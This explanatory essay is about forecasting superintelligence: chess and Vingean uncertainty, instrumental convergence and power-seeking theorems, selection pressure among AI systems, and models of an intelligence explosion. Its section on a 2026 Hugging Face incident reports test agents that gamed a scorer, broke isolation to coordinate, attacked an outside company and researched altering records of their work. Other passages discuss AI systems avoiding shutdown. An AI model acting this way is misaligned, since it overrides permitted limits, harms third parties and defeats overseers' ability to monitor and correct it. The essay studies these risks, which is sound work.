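Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the strong Event Horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. If you knew exactly where it would move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore couldn't build a better player than themselves and still foresee its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* describes this as the general pattern with sufficiently intelligent programs. We become less confident about their exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

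Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the second half of this. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a gap of 400 points, E = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91. The stronger player might, for example, win 85 games out of a hundred, draw 12 and lose 3. With a gap of 800 points the expected score is 0.99. The weaker player can work this out without understanding a single one of the moves.

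Predicting who will win a chess game is different from predicting the moves, even roughly. *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary opponent. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using your probabilities. At every turn you have the same expectations about both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

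A perfect reasoner couldn't hold both sets of beliefs, because it would follow each possible sequence of moves to the end and arrive at the same forecast for both opponents. You can hold both because you can't do that calculation, but you do have other evidence that Deep Blue plays well. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect the move is better than you realized, whereas you assume that an unlikely move from RandomBlue is a bad one chosen at random.

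A chess player's moves are easier to predict with help from a stronger player, though only as probabilities. The computer scientist Regan (2024) has a model that estimates how likely a player is to choose each possible move. It uses the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and treats the player as rational within limits. Humans would have no such help in predicting the most intelligent system in the world, unless they could trust another system of similar ability.

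Chess ratings can be used to forecast results because they summarise past games that all started from the same position and followed the same rules. Nobody has a record of superhuman systems acting freely in the world, where the sides seldom start out equal and may not agree on any rules. Even in chess, skill is not enough without resources, since a player with only a king left cannot beat anyone.

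### When the goal is unknown

The whole example also relies on knowing what Deep Blue wants. Suppose that a player rated 400 points above you may be trying to win or may, for reasons of its own, be trying to lose. If it is trying to lose and you are trying to win, it will almost certainly succeed. If you think the two aims equally likely, its expected score is

0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.45,

slightly less than you would expect from a player of your own strength who wanted to win. Knowing about its skill still lets you expect a lopsided result, but you can't say which way it will go.

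AI developers are closer to this position than Deep Blue's programmers were. Those programmers wrote the criterion their machine used to evaluate chess positions, whereas training can give today's models aims their developers didn't expect, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

*Vingean uncertainty* suggests that we can know something about what an agent builds even when we don't know its goal. If we found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that the pipes had to keep their shape and that the cables carried electricity efficiently. We might conclude that the machine had an intelligent designer, even if we didn't know what it was for. The article connects this with the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. But the inference starts from a finished machine. We could have predicted much less before seeing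 it, and we still wouldn't know whether to welcome it afterwards.

Chess also confines its players to the board. *Keep the Future Human* notes that a top chess program may make moves nobody can predict but generally does nothing except play chess, whereas general-purpose systems learn many different tasks. Yudkowsky (2015) similarly writes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. We could not be as sure of the limits of a machine that can act in the wider world.

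In the worst case, which Arbital calls strong uncontainability, the machine can use facts unknown to us in ways we wouldn't recognise beforehand as likely to work. People in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen the options open to people in the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. Human psychology may hold many such surprises, since it is complicated and people have often been astonished by what works on it. So the chess result applies best where we know both the goal and the rules. In an open world, a forecaster who is sure that a machine will achieve its goal still needs to know what that goal is and what is possible.

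### Forecasts that survive

Physical limits are the safest part of a forecast. Arbital's contributors argue that we know chemistry well enough to expect that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We can also be fairly confident from physics that it won't travel faster than light. The absence of alien visitors is weak additional evidence, since it would be harder to explain if such travel were possible. Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, proposed starting from exclusions of this kind. Vinge had suggested, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the singularity any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear counterexamples.

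A superintelligence's own forecasts would also suffer from the growth of small errors that Lorenz described. AI Impacts considers a pinball that bounces between disks, where each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After twelve collisions it has grown by a factor of

5¹² ≈ 244 million,

which turns an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than that, no intelligence could predict its path any further. A machine that was free to steer the ball could still control where it went, however, so a limit on prediction isn't always a limit on power.

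Such bounds could be wrong if we have misunderstood the laws of nature, and every earlier generation had misunderstood some of them. They also show only what won't happen. The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation could spread through space but doesn't show that it would want to. When Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would send out a spherical wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction of that speed, he was also assuming something about its aims.

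Conditional claims remain possible too, and Popper explicitly allows for them. Bostrom thought that the world after a singularity would probably settle into one of fairly few states, each maximizing something that its most influential creators valued. If we knew their values, and the systems adopted them, we could say which state to expect. The prediction depends heavily on those two conditions. Bostrom also warned that even if we knew the value, it might be hard to calculate which physical arrangement would maximize it.

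A forecaster can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. If people reliably direct a superhuman system to find security holes in software, a forecaster can expect it to find more than human experts would, even though no one could list the holes in advance. Bostrom expected that forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of several independent, competing systems. Like the chess forecast, these predictions require a known aim and some reason to think that the system can achieve it.

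Forecasts of particular inventions do much worse. MacIntyre's argument shows that nobody can describe an invention in advance if it requires a concept that nobody has yet. People can forecast an invention whose concept already exists, but superior minds may find something better and never build the one forecast.

Institutions and ways of life depend on many inventions and decisions at once, so the uncertainties multiply. A detailed picture of daily life that requires five independent guesses to be right, each with a probability of one half, has about a 3% chance of being true. Vinge's account of merging minds is a picture of this kind. He could describe such minds, so they are not beyond our concepts, but he could not show that the future would contain them. A locked-in institution of the sort Forethought describes would be an exception, since its founders would have designed it to stay the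 same, but a forecaster would first need to know who had founded it and that the lock-in worked.

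## The view that different beginnings lead to similar behaviour

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that expansion into space would help an agent achieve almost any aim, so his forecast of space colonisation may need only a very weak assumption about a superintelligence's aims. If he is right, a forecaster can expect certain behaviour from the first self-improving system without knowing who built it, what they wanted or whether it feels anything.

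### Any goal, but not any means

Bostrom starts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. This seems to make forecasting harder, since an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

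Some philosophers believe in objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. If they are right, very intelligent machines might all arrive at the same final goals, whoever built them. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, includes this view among four possible challenges to that framework. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp moral facts.

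The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version that is more relevant to what people may build. It argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

Even so, Bostrom sees three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

- **Design.** If designers can make a system stably pursue the goal they choose, it will pursue that goal. The forecaster has to know who will build the system and what they will want, and has to be confident that they will succeed.
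- **Inheritance.** A digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives, even after later enhancement. The forecaster has to know whose brain it was and whether the copying or enhancement corrupted anything.
- **Convergence.** Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The forecaster needs to know only that the system has goals, that it is intelligent enough to see what would serve them, and roughly what situation it is in.

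Only convergence allows prediction without detailed knowledge of the origin. Bostrom adds that it is more useful for predicting more intelligent agents, because they are less likely to overlook a good means to their ends. He discusses five intermediate goals, each with exceptions.

| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Exact copies could carry on the work |
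| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will then work for what it wants now | Others will only make deals with it if it changes |
| Better thinking | It will make better decisions | It has reliable advisers, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | It can get more from the same inputs | The technology could help rebels overthrow it |
| Resources | Matter, energy and time serve almost any project | Rivals already hold whatever is within reach |

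Omohundro had drawn up a similar list, but Bostrom dislikes his word "drives". People have no drive to fill in tax returns, yet most fill them in because not doing so would interfere with many other things they want.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count, if it lost nothing by doing so and had no better use for the resources.

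### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's argument was informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified agent in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). The agent always knows which of a finite number of states it is in, and its actions move it from state to state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

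They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values each step compared with the one before, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

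The theorem is based on counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there, and aims only to maximize its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for worlds in which one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, and perhaps more. For every reward function that favours the smaller set of outcomes, swapping the rewards between outcomes gives another that favours the larger set. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

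Real machines don't fit these assumptions well, because they seldom see the whole state of their world and even superhuman ones rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many ways of making decisions besides optimal ones, but applying it to trained systems takes a further step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The experiments with insecure code show that training can produce dispositions nobody intended.

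The phrase "most reward functions" also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards. Designers try to choose good reward functions rather than assign rewards at random, although Turner and colleagues suspect that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. The proof does not establish that an agent that gains power will take it from people.

### How weak the tendency may be

Something can be useful to have but not worth the effort of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

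Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. We have no reason to expect it to prefer any one outcome to another, and knowing how much it wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it wants the others. The agent may also care about how an outcome comes about; for instance, it might dislike interrupting its calculation of π to seize resources. Gallow notes that many earlier formal treatments, including Turner's, leave out such preferences.

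With only two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that our uncertainty about how much the agent wants any given outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about the expected value of an act that leads to outcome i with probability pᵢ then has standard deviation

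σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

For an act with one certain outcome this is σ, but for one with four equally likely outcomes it is σ/2, because likes and dislikes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

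He also finds a bias towards keeping desires. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and choose between a and b later, or adopt new ones that will certainly make it choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third. If it is equally likely to want any of the three most, it keeps its desires two times out of three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

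The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. If there are a hundred prizes, there is only a 1% chance that the agent wants the first one most, so it will almost certainly wait. The reasoning is much the same as with the four cards.

However, an option that gives an agent more choices can also put its survival at risk. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow shows that a random agent that sticks to its plans is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, since only playing leads to further choices.

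He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If asked for a number up to a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is unlikely to pick either.

Other philosophers have questioned different steps in Bostrom's argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* maintains that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts support dangerous convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power only up to a point. Nation-states, for example, seek power but don't necessarily try to destroy every rival.

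Gallow's agent is no more realistic than Turner's, and he would probably agree, since he grants the random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to expect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. People mostly train AI systems for long and demanding work, such as writing software, doing research or making money. Computing power and information are useful for such work more often than for satisfying a randomly chosen desire. A forecaster may therefore have better grounds for expecting convergence than Gallow's results provide, but those grounds include knowing what developers train their systems to do, which is part of a singularity's origin.

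### Selection among competing systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes similar predictions from competition, without assuming that every system reasons about its goals. He observes that people formed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. Similarly, we may be able to predict which traits will spread among AI systems without knowing how anyone will build them.

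1. Many developers make AI systems with different traits.
2. Developers copy and build on the systems that succeed, so traits pass from one generation to the next.
3. Some traits help systems to spread.
4. Those traits therefore become more common, whatever the original designers intended.

Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, uses the word for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems have selfish motives. A system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors would be selfish in this sense.

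Like Vinge, Hendrycks expects competition to favour less restrained machines. His main example is a company that tells its AI agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The looser rule gives the agents extra options that will occasionally be useful.

Selection can make the starting point matter surprisingly little. Suppose that one agent in a hundred has the looser rule, and that such agents multiply 20% faster per generation than the others. The odds of finding one start at 1:99 and grow by a factor of

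1.2ⁿ

over n generations, so these agents become the majority in the 26th generation. If only one agent in ten thousand had the looser rule at the start, they would need 51. A beginning a hundred times less favourable delays the outcome by 25 generations but doesn't prevent it.

This holds only while the looser rule is more profitable. If courts and customers made lawbreaking cost more than it earned, the strict rule would spread by the same arithmetic. The numbers are also invented, and nobody has measured such an advantage among real agents.

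The argument would be weaker if one project led by a wide margin. Hendrycks describes a fictional laboratory that discovers a simple method for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others have less reason to develop their own. The intentions of its researchers then shape most or all of the world's advanced systems. He considers this scenario highly improbable. The argument would also be weaker if competing laboratories agreed to keep the strict rule and could detect cheating, because this would remove the advantage of loosening it. For much the same reason, Hendrycks recommends institutions that encourage cooperation.

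Even a monopoly would not end selection entirely, since a laboratory still chooses among its own training runs and may favour the models that look best on its tests. But a forecaster who relies on competition needs some information about the origin, namely how many projects there are, how close together they are and whether they can enforce an agreement. Bostrom's predictions, by contrast, are clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He concedes that nobody fully understands how the reasons for acquiring resources change when an agent might face others as powerful as itself.

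### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested whether its AI agents could exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks mistakenly had no solution. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

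Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to efforts to get a passing score on the impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

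Much of this fits the idea of convergence. Information, access, help from others and freedom from scrutiny are useful for passing almost any test, and the agents pursued all of them. They even did extensive research on how to alter the records of their own work. Self-preservation fits less well, because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments the group could learn from.

The investigators acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity, and that to analyse the transcripts they had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Even a complete record would be weak evidence about all possible agents, because the attackers were copies of a few models from one company, not 700 independent cases. The attackers may also have acted out of habit, since a model that is rewarded for cheating during training becomes more likely to cheat again, whether or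 not other intelligent agents would do the same.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Researchers could also put systems with very different training in the same situation. If nearly all of them targeted the scorer, convergence would be a better explanation than one company's training methods.

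The agents' situation also mattered. Those that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and only a small minority of all the agents launched joined the message board. The behaviour was therefore only a tendency, even among near-identical systems.

### How much detail convergence gives

In June 2026, a forecaster relying on convergence could reasonably have predicted that agents unable to pass a test honestly would tend to look for information about how it was scored. That warning would have been useful to anyone designing the test, but the forecaster could not have named Hugging Face, the week of the attack or the number of attackers.

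Bostrom expects the same limit to apply to a superintelligence. We may be able to predict some of its intermediate goals but, as with the chess program, not its particular moves. The theorems give no dates, because each step is a stage in a decision and could last a second or a year.

Convergence is also little help in predicting whether an intelligence explosion will happen. If better thinking helps with most goals, many systems will have a reason to improve themselves. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that this motive is not enough, because a system must also be able to raise its intelligence quickly. People in today's laboratories already direct AI systems to work on better ones, whether or not the systems have a motive of their own.

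## Forecasting the speed from the feedback loop

Even if we know that many different agents would seek computing power, we can't infer how soon they would get it. To predict dates, modellers study the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the work of improving AI. They hope to measure this speedup early on and use it to calculate how fast progress will be later.

### Doublings that add up to a date

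Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computers. Programs that work at human speed then take over the design, and they run on the computers they design. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

However many doublings we add, the total time never exceeds four years. In the model, computers pass every finite speed within those four years, so it has a finite-time singularity.

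Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, was an early modeller of this kind of growth. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, his essay *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used differential equations in which the labour of AI systems speeds up Moore's law. The essay was much less definite about when this growth would start, placing the first self-improving AI somewhere between 1991 and 2045.

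The doublings must also shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time would still grow without limit. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would take about four years, but there would be no date by which every level had been passed. The equation dA/dt = A log A, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses, gives roughly this pattern.

A singularity in a fitted curve can also fail to arrive. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth has been slowing since about 1970, largely because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The loop in which more people produced more food and more food supported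 more people no longer worked as before.

### The growth equation

The standard model today comes from economics, where Charles Jones introduced a version of it in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

- A is the quality of AI software. One can measure it by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, A has tripled.
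- E is the effective amount of research labour, human or automated.
- λ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling E multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts.
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate of A by 2^β.

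While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

and c is a constant. Each doubling of A now has two opposite effects on the percentage growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and it makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β.

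Modellers usually compare the two effects with the returns ratio, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite, as in the four-year example (where ε = 1). If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls.

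These papers do not all use the letter r for the same quantity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent 1 + ε instead of λ/β. The two quantities cross 1 together and are almost equal when β is close to 1, so the difference is easy to miss.

### Nine doublings in seventeen months

The paper behind the September appeal by Hinton, Bengio and others contains a worked example. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. Each later doubling takes

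(1/2)^0.39 ≈ 0.76

times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Growth rate afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

After about seventeen months, software is 512 times as good as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

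The example measures time from the point when AI has fully automated AI research, so it doesn't give a calendar date. It also assumes that progress starts at the present pace, which leaves out any jump in speed when the automated workforce first appears. That workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would fill a researcher's working day. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, perhaps ten times more or fewer. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of people for research. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's.

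If the series continues forever, all the doublings after the ninth fit into less than two months. Li and colleagues calculate that the equation reaches infinity at 19 months. It does so at 16.7 months if 4.5 months describes only the initial growth rate, so that the first doubling is already slightly faster. Li and colleagues warn that these are illustrations rather than forecasts, and Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as a sign that the equation has broken down. At some point physical and computational limits must push r below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then, and we can't work it out from an estimate of r made at the start.

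### Where the two exponents come from

Chan and colleagues took their values of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill (2025), averaging the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with the average rate at which the software had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and, for two of the three fields, extend well below 1.

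The value of λ looks wrong. If it were really 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although they would still get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic and blame the data. They had only one average growth rate for each field's software, not a year-by-year record. Suppose that A grows at a steady rate g_A while research effort grows at a steady rate g_E. The equation then requires that λg_E = βg_A, or

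r = λ/β = g_A / g_E.

Data from steady growth show the ratio of the exponents but not their individual sizes. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits the data no better than a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is reliable even though the exponents are not.

The ratio r alone shows whether growth runs away, but the speed depends on ε = β(r − 1). The following figures keep r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and change only λ and β.

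| λ | β | ε | Months until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 44 |

A forecaster could therefore know r exactly and still be unsure whether the acceleration would take a year and a half or nearly four years. All these times are also proportional to the length of the first doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of software progress that range from about a threefold to a tenfold improvement a year. At a threefold improvement, a doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, which raises Chan and colleagues' figure from 17 months to 29.

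Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of staff, which grew at continuous rates of about 1.3 and 0.85 a year. With a weight of two thirds on computing power, total effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Software improved at 1.1, so r is about 0.96. This may be too low, because OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly. Still, the favourable values of r come from measuring effort by counting papers.

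### How the other models differ

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that hardware stayed fixed once AI could do all AI research. They concluded that software improvements alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated what would follow. Their simulation has two inputs: the labour that designs new algorithms, which grows as the software improves, and the computing power for testing them, which stays constant. They assume that better software and more computing power each contributed half of recent progress in AI. If so, progress would at first fall to half its present pace once the supply of chips stopped growing, and software would have to improve twice as fast as it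 does today to make up the difference.

In 2026 Davidson and Houlden joined the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek to model several feedback loops at once. Better AI can speed up chip design as well as software, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the test for acceleration then uses a table in which each entry gives the percentage by which one kind of progress speeds up when the stock of something else rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

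Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either loop alone would fizzle out, because 0.8 is less than 1. But when software and hardware both improve by 1%, each kind of progress speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, so progress keeps accelerating. A forecaster who measured only the software loop could therefore wrongly rule out explosive growth. The hardware loop is slower, however, because factories take years to build.

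The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models the handover from people to machines in stages. AI first automates coding and later acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. The model gives a range of dates for these stages and for the superintelligence that may follow. In this model, better AI means better researchers as well as more of them, which the standard equation captures poorly. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

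The main disagreement among modellers is about what extra researchers, however many or however good, can achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024 and $1 billion on computing power for research. After adjusting such figures, Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of research spending at about two thirds. In a common economic formula, the share of spending on an input shows how much that input contributes to the result, so research effort would be

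(computing power)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3).

If labour doubles and computing power stays the same, effort rises by only 26%. The effective value of r falls to a third, from 1.39 to 0.46, so the feedback loop dies out. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates remains above 1 after this correction.

Other formulas limit how fast software progress can become. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers one in which labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other. With the substitution value he examines, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would rule out infinite growth, though a year's progress would still take only about twelve days.

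Nobody knows which formula is right. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies could replace computing power with labour. When they treated all computing power alike, the two looked like good substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the two became strong complements, and a software explosion with a fixed supply of chips looked impossible. The answer depends mainly on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated researchers might find better ways to do it.

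Past progress may also have depended on the growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new methods help only at ever larger scales, freezing the supply of chips would slow software progress too. But developers may have found such methods because they expected more chips and looked for ways to use them. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

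Experiments take time as well as chips. In the example with nine doublings, the last doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so automated researchers could keep shortening them. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

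The equation has no such delays. Economists designed it for a world in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. With infinitely many researchers, it would give infinite progress at once, which is absurd because some discoveries have to build on others.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, raised a related objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He called it very unlikely that AI would speed up progress a hundredfold within a few years if the time spent training models is included. He also saw no sign that language models would surpass every human in some domain, as AlphaGo did at Go. This second argument weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a prize for solving the problem, described it as apparently settled.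 The result doesn't affect his first argument, because proofs need no training runs.

### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that research usually meets diminishing returns because people make the easy discoveries first. His evidence includes computer chips. In the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If each gain in machine intelligence takes more work than the last, those who expect the gains to accelerate bear the burden of proof.

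The growth equation already allows for this, since β is positive whenever ideas get harder to find. Growth still runs away if the workforce expands fast enough to compensate. Thorstad's example can even support the case for runaway growth. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same decades. By the formula for steady growth, r was around 5. Chip research didn't run away, because companies had to hire people to design each new generation of chips instead of having the existing chips do it.

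This reply depends on how one measures the output. Density doubled twenty times, but no one would say that computers became a million times as intelligent. Thorstad emphasises that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in what machines can do. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that the intelligence of AI has plausibly grown much more slowly than the combined effect of chips and algorithms, so r would be lower if measured in intelligence. But a small gain in intelligence might be as useful as many extra researchers, which would raise r. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against runaway growth in intelligence than against runaway growth in the number of automated researchers.

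### The strength of the loop today

All these calculations of r assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is the same as r. They take it to be about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year.
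2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
3. The number of points gained when algorithms improve by a given proportion, for which they use 6.5 per unit of natural logarithm.

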